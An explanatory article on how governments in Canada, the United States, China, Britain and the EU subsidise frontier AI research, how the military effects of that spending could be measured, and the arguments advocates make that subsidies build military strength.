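# Government subsidies for frontier AI research and military competition

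## What counts as a subsidy, and how its military effect could be measured

Government subsidies for frontier AI research are the grants, tax relief, cheap computing, equity investment on favourable terms and development contracts that states use to lower the cost or risk of building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments justify the spending by citing economic growth, control over sensitive data and national security, among other reasons. Some of the spending reflects a hope that strong AI laboratories will give a country stronger armed forces than its rivals. Some people argue that subsidies do build military strength this way. Sceptics reply that private capital and the speed at which armed forces adopt commercially available AI matter far more. Others fear that subsidies mainly provoke rivals into spending more.

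A Canadian case shows how much evidence is needed to choose between these views. In March 2025 the federal government finalised a contribution of up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million project by Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The project buys computing capacity at a new data centre, where Cohere planned to train some of its models, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. The Government of Canada (2025) gave commercial aims for the funding, which were to bring Cohere's models to market faster and help it compete with better-funded foreign firms. A year and a half later the defence company Thales announced that it and Cohere would use AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence, to help maintain and support Royal Canadian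 Navy ships.

Canada paid part of Cohere's computing bill, and its navy later adopted Cohere's software, but this sequence does not show that the payment made the navy stronger. Cohere might have built the same product without the money, and Thales did not mention the computing that Ottawa had helped to buy when it announced the navy work. Measuring the effect would require knowing how often ships are ready for sea with the software, how often they would have been ready without it, and how much of the difference is due to the C$240 million. Even then, the navy has gained on its rivals only if they have not made the same improvement.

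### Subsidies, purchases and contracts that are both

A subsidy is public support that lowers the cost or risk of research for a firm or laboratory. The C$240 million is a clear example. Procurement is the government's purchase of a product or service. Hemmadi (2026), for example, reported that Canada's federal IT department was paying Cohere C$339,000 for a one-year software licence. Procurement acts as a subsidy only to the extent that it pays for research the firm would not otherwise do, and a short licence for an existing model pays for very little such research.

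The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government that confers a benefit. Grants, loans, share purchases and forgone taxes can all be contributions. Benefit is harder to establish, and the treaty judges it by comparison with the market. A government loan confers a benefit if the firm pays less for it than for a comparable commercial loan. A share purchase confers one if it departs from the usual practice of private investors.

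In October 2026 Canada committed to buy up to C$1.6 billion of equity in Cohere. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, describes the deal as a "commercial investment". Private investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, are also investing. If the government pays the same price as Nvidia on the same terms, it has given Cohere no subsidy by the treaty's test for shares, however large the sum. But Cohere also promised at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada, at least C$1.7 billion of computing there and a Canadian headquarters. A private investor has little reason to ask for these things, and a government that wants them may pay more for its shares to get them.

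Research contracts are harder still to classify, because the government pays for work whose results the firm can often keep. *Article 21.5 DSU Appellate Body Report United States—Measures Affecting Trade* (Hillman and Reynolds, 2020) traces the whole of a fifteen-year dispute over this issue. The European Union complained that research contracts from NASA and the US Department of Defense subsidised the aircraft maker Boeing's airliners. Boeing kept the patents, and the government took a free licence for its own purposes. The WTO's original panel asked who mainly benefited. It classed the NASA contracts and the cost-sharing defence agreements as transfers of funds to Boeing, and the ordinary defence contracts as purchases of a service. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that test and compared the NASA and cost-sharing deals to joint ventures. It made no finding on the ordinary defence contracts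 because it lacked enough evidence.

Neven and Sykes, in *United States–Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft (Second Complaint)*, considered the argument over categories a distraction from whether the whole package of money, access to government staff and facilities, and patent rights overpaid Boeing for its work. Their approach seems more useful, and it explains how one contract can be partly a subsidy. Hillman and Reynolds point out that if the research yields only military technology, a free licence may be a fair return for the Pentagon. If the research also improves airliners, Boeing collects nearly all of the civilian return, and the subsidy is the difference between what the Pentagon earns and the higher return a private investor would have demanded.

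Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Language models qualify, since software that handles repair paperwork for a shipping line can do the same for a navy. A British scheme of 2026 buys dual-use research on terms close to Boeing's. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the state acts as an early customer, and the firms develop technology to meet a public need and keep the intellectual property. One of the first two winners, the defence technology company Arondite, received £3.1 million for a system that lets the armed forces swap AI models in and out of Arondite's software platform, Cobalt. Part of that sum buys the Ministry of Defence a tool and part pays for a product that Arondite can sell elsewhere, but outsiders can't easily tell how the money is divided.

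Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date and the research that produces them. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic are examples, but it is doubtful whether Cohere's models qualify. Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) notes that Cohere has tried to set itself apart from those two companies by concentrating on models for businesses and governments. The Canadian government hopes that new capital will let Cohere build "far more advanced models", which suggests that its current models are behind the frontier. Evidence about subsidies to Cohere may therefore not apply to frontier AI.

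A military-relevant capability is also different from a fielded one. A military-relevant capability would help armed forces or intelligence services if they used it, whether or not they already do. A fielded capability is one that armed forces have bought, integrated and can use in operations. Thales expects that AI agents could one day support predictive maintenance and faster operational planning, but the Canadian navy has not yet fielded those abilities. Cobalt appears to be a fielded capability, since the Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use it to coordinate missions.

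### Four links between the money and a military advantage

Anyone who says that a subsidy speeds up a country's military progress is making four claims at once:

1. Addition: the money causes research that would not otherwise have happened.
2. Direction: the research goes where the funder wants it to go.
3. Uptake: the results reach the armed forces as fielded capability.
4. Response: the gain survives whatever rivals do in reply.

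The shares passed on at each link multiply, so one weak link reduces the total effect. Suppose a government spends $100 million and each link passes on 80% of what reaches it. If only uptake falls, to 10%, because the armed forces are slow to buy, the final effect is one-eighth of what it would have been.

| Value remaining, in $ million | Every link at 80% | Uptake at 10%, the rest at 80% |
|---|---|---|
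| Public money spent | 100 | 100 |
| After addition | 80 | 80 |
| After direction | 64 | 64 |
| After uptake | 51 | 6 |
| After response | 41 | 5 |

Better steering would hardly help the programme in the right-hand column, because even if addition, direction and response were all 100%, only $10 million of the original $100 million would remain.

The figures are invented and the arithmetic is simplified. Addition can exceed 100% if public money attracts private money. Response can fall below zero if a rival reacts so strongly that the subsidising state ends up relatively weaker than it began. If a rival exactly cancels the gain, the subsidy has still had an effect, because both sides have more capable forces than before. Short-run averages can also mislead, because many research projects fail and a few succeed hugely. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies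 to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024) raises this difficulty about research funding in general.

### What would have happened anyway

The effect of a subsidy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it.

If Ottawa pays the full C$240 million for the Cohere project, private money has to cover the other C$485 million. If Cohere and its backers would have spent the whole C$725 million without the subsidy, it added nothing to total spending and private spending fell by C$240 million, which economists call crowding out. If they would have spent C$485 million, the subsidy raised total spending by exactly C$240 million. If they would have spent nothing, the subsidy brought in C$485 million of private spending, which is called crowding in. The Government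 of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024) says the purpose of the C$700 million programme that funded Cohere was to "crowd in private capital".

Both effects have plausible causes. Failed research leaves lenders little to seize, so a promising firm may lack funds until public money gets a project going. But Van Reenen warns that if research workers are scarce, extra demand may raise the price of research without increasing the amount done. This is a reasonable concern in AI, where laboratories compete for a small pool of specialists.

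The money may also move research from one place to another. A senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that the new data centre would let Cohere move some of its existing activity to Canada. A defence ministry may have good reason to want computing in its own country, but moving work there does not by itself increase the amount being done. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) raises the same concern about tax relief for research, and adds that some firms relabel ordinary spending as research to claim it. In either case, a government could report a rise in research even though the total had not changed.

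Comparing firms that received money with firms that did not can mislead, because governments tend to fund firms that were already promising. The rules of Canada's computing programme give priority to projects that can show a high return on public investment. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) found that in the United States, 61% of those who received competitive AI grants (awards for a specific research project) between 2017 and May 2023 were repeat recipients. It attributes this partly to the competence that earlier winners can demonstrate. Cohere itself had raised about US$1.6 billion by October 2026, before Ottawa announced the share purchase. Such a firm would probably outgrow an unsubsidised start-up even without help, and a simple comparison would credit the subsidy with the whole difference. When a government supports a firm that was already falling behind, the same comparison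 would understate the subsidy's effect.

Researchers use three statistical methods to try to address this problem. The most convincing studies that use them rely on a natural experiment, an event or rule that gives support to some but not to similar others.

An instrumental variable is something that changes how much public money a firm or industry receives but affects its research only through that money. Such variables are hard to find. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses predicted changes in defence research spending, on the reasoning that defence budgets depend more on threats and politics than on the prospects of any one industry.

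Regression discontinuity compares firms just above and just below a funding cut-off. If a programme funds every application that scores 70 or more, firms that scored 69 and 70 were very similar beforehand, so a later difference between them probably comes from the funding. The estimate applies only to firms near the cut-off, and a leading laboratory is unlikely to be one of them.

Matched difference-in-differences pairs each subsidised firm with a similar unsubsidised one and compares how much each has changed since the subsidy began. The method assumes that both firms would have changed by the same amount without the subsidy, and it cannot correct for differences missing from the data, such as one firm having better ideas.

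Frontier Economics rates methods on a five-level scale of reliability. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the money, are at level five. Instrumental variables and discontinuity designs are at level four, and matched comparisons are at level three. A targeted search for randomised trials in research funding found one.

All of these methods work best with many firms, and only a handful work at the frontier. A related technique, the synthetic control, can be used for a single case by combining several unsubsidised firms into one artificial comparison, but it is hard to say which firms would make a convincing comparison for OpenAI. Different kinds of support can also overlap. In under two years Cohere received the computing contribution, the software licence, the navy work and the promise of a share purchase, and no method will easily separate their effects. The methods also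 work best for measuring addition, because firms record research spending in money. They are harder to apply to response, which involves a few large states watching one another, because there is almost nothing to match or randomise.

### Contracts, patents and benchmark scores as stand-ins

Military capability has no agreed unit, and governments keep much of it secret. Researchers therefore count things that ought to go with it.

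Contracts are the most direct of these stand-ins, but they record what a government has agreed to buy, not what it uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though actual payments may be far lower. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on the contract paperwork, which took a lawsuit to obtain and was in large part heavily redacted. The prototypes became the basis for tools now running on classified networks, but nobody could have learned this from the original awards. Contract data can also omit a supplier. The Canadian navy's work with Cohere came through a task order to Thales under an existing ship-support contract, so a search for contracts in Cohere's name could easily miss it.

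Patents show where research has produced something new, and analysts can use official classification codes to sort them into military, civilian and mixed. Hillman and Reynolds did this for Boeing, one of the world's largest defence contractors. Between 2002 and 2011 it filed 14 purely military patents and 38 mixed ones, together about 1.2% of its total, which clearly understates the size of its military business. Citations add some information, since a patent that cites an earlier one has probably drawn on it. Boeing cited military or mixed patents 172 times in those years, and 128 of those citations came in civilian applications. But Bloom and colleagues caution that firms sometimes cite for strategic reasons and that patent examiners add citations of their own. Boeing's citations also trace knowledge from military research into civilian products, whereas a subsidy to a commercial AI laboratory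 is supposed to work in the opposite direction.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Of the three stand-ins, benchmark scores are the best measure of the state of the frontier but the worst measure of the state of an army, because they test a model on its own. A military unit has to connect the model to its own data on a network it trusts, train people to use it, and keep it working when outside connections fail. When announcing the navy work, Cohere's co-founder stressed that its agents can run in disconnected environments, but a benchmark score doesn't show whether they can. Two countries whose laboratories score equally well may have very different amounts of AI in service, and a country with a weaker model may even use more AI than one with a stronger model.

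## How governments pay for frontier AI research

Governments support AI research with grants, shared computers, tax relief, investment funds, chip subsidies and development contracts. Officials choose the work that a grant or contract pays for, while a tax deduction goes to every qualifying firm and lets the firm choose its research. The cost of a grant is also easier to see, because tax relief appears only as uncollected revenue. The United States uses nearly all of these instruments, and its largest tax measures are far larger than its AI grants. China relies more on state investment funds and on help from provinces and cities.

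### Research grants and the Genesis Mission

A research grant pays a university, laboratory or firm to carry out a project, usually one it proposed. The most prominent new source of such grants in the United States is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025.

Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the new effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that connects government supercomputers and commercial cloud computing to the federal government's scientific data. Researchers are to use the platform to train scientific foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks within a field) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate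 parts of experiments. The order's goals include faster discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance", higher productivity and a better return on public research spending.

The Energy Department is well suited to run a programme with both civilian and military aims. It owns 17 national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department must run the American Science and Security Platform under rules on classified information, supply chains and the vetting of outside users. But the six priority fields in the order are all civilian or dual-use: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The department must also report each year on scientific advances, publications, prototypes and commercial uses. Although the order sets a security goal,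 it does not require the department to report whether the armed forces use any of the results.

The Genesis Mission order provides no money. It makes the agencies' work "subject to available appropriations", so they can spend only what Congress has approved. The administration announced the first large sum in July 2026, in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026). More than 15 agencies are to contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities to a new list of 18 scientific challenges.

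Most of the challenges are civilian, such as finding cures for childhood cancers and planning the electricity grid. Three directly concern weapons or nuclear deterrence. The Pentagon and the nuclear security agency will use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The agency will also automate the testing of new materials for its own use, and train models to trace nuclear material and the debris from an explosion to their source.

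According to *The Week of July 27, 2026* (AIP, 2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, the Pentagon said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. If both sums count towards the $5 billion, the Pentagon is supplying close to 30% of it, a larger share than the list of challenges might suggest.

On the day of the $5 billion announcement, the Energy Department also named 278 research projects, which are funded from a separate, much smaller sum. AIP puts the department's contribution at just over $250 million, and the call for applications, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026), had offered slightly more. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to *Secretary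 of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). About 138 other companies take part without leading a project.

The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to help build and run nuclear power plants more cheaply. The other 277 will receive less than $1 million each on average, far too little to train a leading general-purpose model. The teams also get access to the platform's supercomputers and to commercial AI models, but these amounts don't include the value of that access. As of July, the department reserved the right to cancel any award during negotiations.

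Genesis therefore pays mostly for the use of AI in science, and very little for frontier AI research. It could still produce military results. The nuclear security agency both funds and uses the weapons research, so a useful tool would not need a separate military buyer. But if such a tool sped up the design of a warhead component, that would be evidence about subsidies for applied science, and only weak evidence about subsidies for companies like OpenAI.

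### Pledges that flow from companies to the state

In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, a partnership that the Department of Energy set up in February. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研*, from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). In July the Department of Energy (2026) had announced more than $800 million in pledges from consortium members, and the two totals may overlap.

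Through these pledges, AI companies give resources to publicly funded research rather than receive subsidies. Adding the $2.4 billion to the government's $5 billion would therefore combine flows that run in opposite directions.

The companies may still benefit from the arrangement. Computing credits probably cost a supplier less than their face value, and scientists who learn to work with one company's tools may go on to buy them. Membership can also lead to public money, as Wilkinson notes that large teams had to include a private partner to apply for the $293 million. How much computing the scientists will get is uncertain. Cloud capacity is scarce and expensive, and 凤凰网 reported that it was unclear how the companies would reserve the promised share for research.

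### New money and moved money

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a congressional committee on the day of the July announcement that total federal funding for research was set to fall in 2027. He also said that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The government is therefore funding part of the Genesis Mission by moving money from other fields, and in some cases from other kinds of AI research.

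The NSF is the largest federal funder of university research in computer science. The president's budget request for the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, would give it $4.0 billion, down from $8.8 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI among its agency-wide investments, but Alessandra Zimmermann, who tracks science budgets at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told Scientific American that the request would cut the NSF's basic AI research by 32%. Applied AI research at the defence and energy departments would rise. The request would therefore shift AI funding from open-ended work under a civilian agency to applied work under departments with military responsibilities.

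The Energy Department's budget request includes $1.2 billion for some quantum computing work and three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories. All of that money would come from funds that Congress had earlier approved for hydrogen energy projects, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). The department's Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's physics and chemistry research, would lose 13% of its budget. Its computing division would lose only 1%, but the request would cut mathematics and computing research to spend more on AI and powerful computers.

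On a smaller scale, the request would raise spending on AI measurement and standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by $17 million, to $73 million. Most of the increase would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and security flaws. The request would cut quantum research in the same programme by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million.

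The budget request would cut even defence research. According to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it would take $3 billion from basic defence research and $1 billion from applied, while raising total defence spending by 42%, to over $1.5 trillion. Funding for applied AI can grow within that smaller research total only if funding for other defence research falls by more than the overall cut.

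Congress may not agree to any of this. It rejected the very large cuts the administration requested for 2026. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that, for 2027, the House spending committee backed a 20% cut to the NSF, while the Senate's committee proposed a modest increase. The deadline for a decision is 11 December 2026. Until then, nobody can say how much of the $5 billion adds to American research and how much replaces research that another agency would have funded. Congress has also yet to approve the Pentagon's $1.3 billion for 2027.

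### Shared computing for academics

Academic researchers often cannot afford the computing they need for good AI experiments. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to help them. The National Science Foundation has led a pilot since January 2024. Researchers submit proposals, and successful applicants receive time on a government supercomputer, credits for a commercial cloud service, or access to models and data. The government pays for its own machines and for running the scheme, and companies donate much of the rest. At the launch, Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits.

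The National AI Research Resource is meant to open AI research to people outside the largest companies and to train students, in the hope of keeping the United States ahead in the field. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot has cost far less, largely because it pools computers that agencies already owned. In 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to run the resource more permanently.

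A grant of computing time from the NAIRR pilot lets a university group adapt an existing model or study how it fails, but is not enough to build a competitor to the leading models. NAIRR therefore contributes to the frontier indirectly, through published methods and through students who later join companies or government laboratories. Either could eventually help the armed forces, but it would be very hard to trace that help back to a grant.

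Argonne and Nvidia plan to fit the Energy Department's new Solstice supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough to train large models. Whether Solstice contributes to frontier AI will depend on how the department divides the machine's time between big training runs and the many smaller projects in the Genesis Mission.

### Tax relief on research and data centres

The largest American measures are tax provisions that apply to every industry. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of research done in the United States from their taxable income in the year they incur it. Under the previous rule, in force since 2022, they had to spread the deduction over five years.

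Suppose a profitable company spends $100 million on AI researchers in California. Under the old rule, it could deduct only $10 million in the first year, which saved it $2.1 million at the 21% federal tax rate. Now it can deduct all $100 million in the first year and save $21 million. The total deduction is the same, because the company would have deducted the other $90 million in later years under the old rule. But it now gets $18.9 million of its tax savings sooner, much like an interest-free loan from the government.

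Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that this change would cost about $141 billion over ten years. The same law restored a full first-year deduction for equipment, at an estimated cost of about $363 billion over the same period. Servers and AI chips qualify. A company that buys $1 billion of them can now save $210 million in tax in the first year, compared with $42 million on the ordinary five-year schedule for computers.

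These sums are many times larger than the Genesis Mission's funding, but only part of the relief goes to AI, and a smaller part to frontier research. The relief also favours profitable companies. Microsoft and Google have large taxable profits, so they can use the deductions at once. A laboratory that is losing money has no tax to reduce and must carry the deductions forward to a later year. It may benefit sooner if it rents computing from a profitable cloud company that passes on part of the saving.

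The government uses these rules very little to steer what companies research. A company gets the same deduction for developing a chatbot, a cyber-defence tool or a shampoo. The main condition is where the research is done, since a company must still spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years. The deduction therefore aims to keep research in the United States and has no military purpose.

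State governments also offer tax breaks, mainly to attract data centres. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, exempts their equipment from sales tax. The state legislature's audit commission put the cost at $928 million in the 2023 financial year, before most of the current building boom. States compete for these projects, so an exemption in Virginia may only bring in a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Ohio.

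### Chip subsidies and development contracts

Frontier models need advanced chips, and most of the factories that make those chips are in Taiwan. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to bring more chip manufacturing to the United States. The money goes to manufacturers such as TSMC, Samsung, Micron and Intel. The government later took a stake in Intel. The 2025 tax law also raised a tax credit for investment in chip factories from 25% to 35%.

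National security is an explicit aim of the programme, and companies that accept the grants may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. AI laboratories receive none of the money, but they gain if the new factories make chips cheaper or protect the supply during a crisis over Taiwan. However, a factory takes years to build, and its owner can sell the chips to the highest bidder. The subsidy is therefore more like insurance for the whole industry than support for any particular model.

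Under a development contract, the Pentagon pays a chosen laboratory for work with a stated military purpose, as it did with its 2025 prototype awards. The work therefore reaches the armed forces much more directly, although only part of the payment may count as a subsidy.

### How a Chinese guidance fund works

China's best-known instrument is the guidance fund, a state investment fund that combines public and private capital to invest in priority sectors. Provinces and cities run most of them. The details differ from place to place, but a typical fund works like this:

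1. A ministry, province or city chooses a goal, such as building up a local AI industry, and puts in part of the capital.
2. It looks for other investors to supply the rest. They may be state-owned companies, banks, insurers or private firms.
3. A professional manager, who often works for a state-owned company, runs the fund in return for a fee and a share of any profit.
4. The manager buys shares in companies or puts money into smaller funds, which raise more capital from outside.
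5. After roughly ten years the fund sells its shares and pays back its investors. The government may give up part of its own profit to make the fund more attractive to the others.

By investing through smaller funds, a government can announce very large totals. Suppose a city puts 1 billion yuan into a fund and other investors add 4 billion. The fund then invests its 5 billion in several smaller funds, supplying one-fifth of their combined 25 billion yuan. On paper, each yuan from the city has attracted 24 others. But if a state bank and a provincial power company supplied most of that additional money, the city has mainly attracted public money from elsewhere.

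State-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital that Zerone, a Chinese data company, tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. The market is called private because its funds buy shares in companies that are not listed on a stock exchange.

The state's share could have risen without any increase in state investment if private and foreign investors withdrew. Zerone's figures cover every industry, so they can't show who pays for AI. They also leave out what companies like Alibaba spend on AI from their own profits. Some of the state capital is not a subsidy, since a state-owned insurer may invest on the same terms as a private one.

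Local funds tend to draw companies to the places that finance the funds. A city commonly requires a fund manager to invest a multiple of the city's contribution in local businesses, or to persuade companies to move there. In January 2025 the central government told local officials not to set up funds merely to lure companies from elsewhere and encouraged them to relax the local investment requirements. It also told them to judge a fund by its whole portfolio and tolerate some losses, because officials who fear blame for a single failure tend to avoid young and risky companies.

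### China's national AI fund and other support

In January 2025 China registered a national AI industry investment fund with capital of 60 billion yuan, a little over $8 billion. One of its main backers is the third national fund for the chip industry, which has 344 billion yuan, so the AI fund partly redirects money the state had already raised. Investors can pay in registered capital over several years, so the 60 billion yuan is not the amount AI companies have received. The AI fund is much smaller than the chip fund, which is consistent with China's difficulty in obtaining advanced chips under American export controls.

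A separate national fund for young technology companies followed in December 2025. It has a planned life of 20 years, about twice that of an ordinary venture fund, because research can take a long time to produce returns. The government hopes it will attract about 1 trillion yuan in total, spread across AI and many other technologies.

Cities also subsidise computing directly through vouchers. A company rents computing from an approved data centre, and the voucher covers part of the bill. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers, along with smaller sums to help companies pay for models and training data. The vouchers make experiments cheaper for young companies and bring customers to data centres that might otherwise be partly idle. Unlike an investment fund, the city gets no shares in return, so nearly the whole value of the voucher is a subsidy.

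Governments can also help by making electricity cheaper. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, three Chinese regions with many data centres, were cutting the power bills of some of the largest by up to half. Only data centres that use Chinese chips could qualify. Those chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work, and the discount makes up for some of the difference. The local governments are thus paying AI companies to use Chinese chips. This may make China less vulnerable to export controls, but it may slow the companies' research in the short run if the chips are harder to use.

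The Chinese state also runs AI laboratories. The government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have trained large models and released many of them for anyone to download. Public money pays for their researchers and machines directly, and officials have more say over the research than they would as minority shareholders in a company. But open release weakens any national advantage, since a foreign army can download the same model.

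### Britain and the European Union

Britain has committed £500 million to a Sovereign AI Fund to build up AI companies in Britain and reduce the country's dependence on foreign ones. "Sovereign" here means that a country can use and control important AI systems without another government's permission. That is a security goal in a broad sense, but a company can meet it without doing military work. The government also pays for the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers and young companies, and plans to expand its capacity twentyfold by 2030. The largest when it opened in 2025 was Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million. The Sovereign AI Fund's £500 million, spread over several companies, would cover little of the cost of competing with the leading American laboratories, so the fund is more likely to help British firms in specialised areas.

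European Union law separates funding for civilian and military research. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of over €90 billion for 2021 to 2027, and its projects must focus exclusively on civil applications. A separate European Defence Fund of about €7 billion pays for military research. The civilian rule applies to a project's aim and does not exclude technology that could have military uses. For example, a laboratory can receive Horizon money for a model that reads satellite images of crops, even if an army might later use it to look for tanks. An amendment in December 2025 also opened part of the European Innovation Council, which invests in young companies, to dual-use and defence firms. The European Commission has proposed allowing dual-use research more widely in the next programme, which starts in 2028.

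The EU's largest AI plan is to build computing capacity. The Commission wants to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models. Much of that sum is supposed to come from private investors and national governments. A network of smaller "AI factories", based around public supercomputers, already gives researchers and young companies computing time, much of it free.

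### What governments have announced and what they have spent

Most of the figures above are promises, ceilings or forecasts. The only measured cost for a completed year in the table is Virginia's sales-tax exemption.

| Measure | Sum announced or estimated | How far the money has got |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, all agencies | More than $5 billion | Includes 2027 money that Congress has not yet approved |
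| Genesis Mission, 278 projects | $250–293 million | Teams selected in July 2026, subject to negotiation |
| Company pledges to Genesis | $2.4 billion | Promised tools and credits, which flow to the state |
| Energy Department AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion | Requested, from existing hydrogen funds |
| US research deduction, all industries | About $141 billion over ten years | Forecast of lost revenue |
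| US equipment deduction, all industries | About $363 billion over ten years | Forecast of lost revenue |
| Virginia data-centre exemption | $928 million | Revenue lost in the 2023 financial year |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan | Registered capital, which investors pay in over time |
| Shanghai computing vouchers | 600 million yuan | Announced in July 2025; the cost depends on use |
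| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | Total commitment, not a record of spending |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion | Target that includes private money |

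## The case that subsidies build military strength

The strongest advocates of AI subsidies think governments have promised far too little. In Washington, they include members of two commissions that Congress created and a think tank that grew out of one of them. They argue that companies will not pay for some of the research a country needs, and that a country may end up depending on a rival if it waits for the market.

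### Research that companies will not pay for

A company pays for research when it expects to profit from the results. But other people usually benefit too, because competitors copy the idea and researchers take what they know to their next job. Economists call these benefits spillovers. Suppose a project would cost $100 million, earn the company $80 million and bring everyone else $150 million. The company would turn it down, although society would gain a net $130 million from it. A grant of a little over $20 million would make the project profitable for the company.

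CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* applies this argument to AI. Even companies that invest heavily do less research than is best for society, and they have little reason to pay for work on problems such as privacy and how models reach their answers. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, gives the example of reinforcement learning, a way of training software through rewards. The National Science Foundation funded early work on it in the 1980s, and companies now use it to train chatbots.

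Spillovers are a good argument for subsidising research, but a weaker one for subsidising it to get ahead of a rival, because other countries benefit from them too. Anyone could read the early papers on reinforcement learning, and Chinese laboratories also use the method. The benefits also took decades to arrive. SCSP wants safeguards to stop rivals from exploiting federally funded research, but restricting access to the results would reduce the spillovers that justify the grant.

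Advocates also point out that defence is a public good. It protects every resident, including those who pay nothing, so no company can make a business of selling it to individuals. SCSP wants long-term federal funding for fields that may bring no quick return but are "vital for the public good and national security".

By itself, this shows only that the government should pay for defence. A defence ministry could wait for companies to build good models and then buy them, as it buys trucks. To justify subsidies, advocates have to explain why waiting is dangerous.

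### The danger of waiting

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, gave the fullest explanation in its 2021 final report. In a draft quoted by Defense Daily, its members wrote that "Americans have not recognized the assertive role the government will have to play". *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the final report, argues that a "passive national approach", which lets companies set the research agenda and assumes that the government can adapt the results later, "will not win this strategic competition".

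They worried that companies had concentrated their research on machine learning, in which software learns from data, and that universities were losing the people who might have tried something else. Between 2004 and 2018, 131 AI professors left American universities for industry. The armed forces might one day need a technique that nobody had developed because no company had found it profitable.

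The commission's example looks weaker now, because the narrow focus on machine learning produced today's frontier models. The research the market chose proved much more useful than the commission feared. The commission's general worry may still be right, since nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have produced.

The argument about dependence on foreign chips has held up better. An army that relies on AI needs chips in wartime, but a company buying them in peacetime has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that a war would not cut off. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant made the vast majority of the most advanced chips, and that only 110 miles of water separated it from China. They wrote that spending about $35 billion on American chip factories "should be an easy decision". Congress set aside slightly more the following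 year.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, extended the argument from chips to models. American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees see this as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, "backed by state policy and capital", and want the United States to build its own alternative. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company. Small and rural American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

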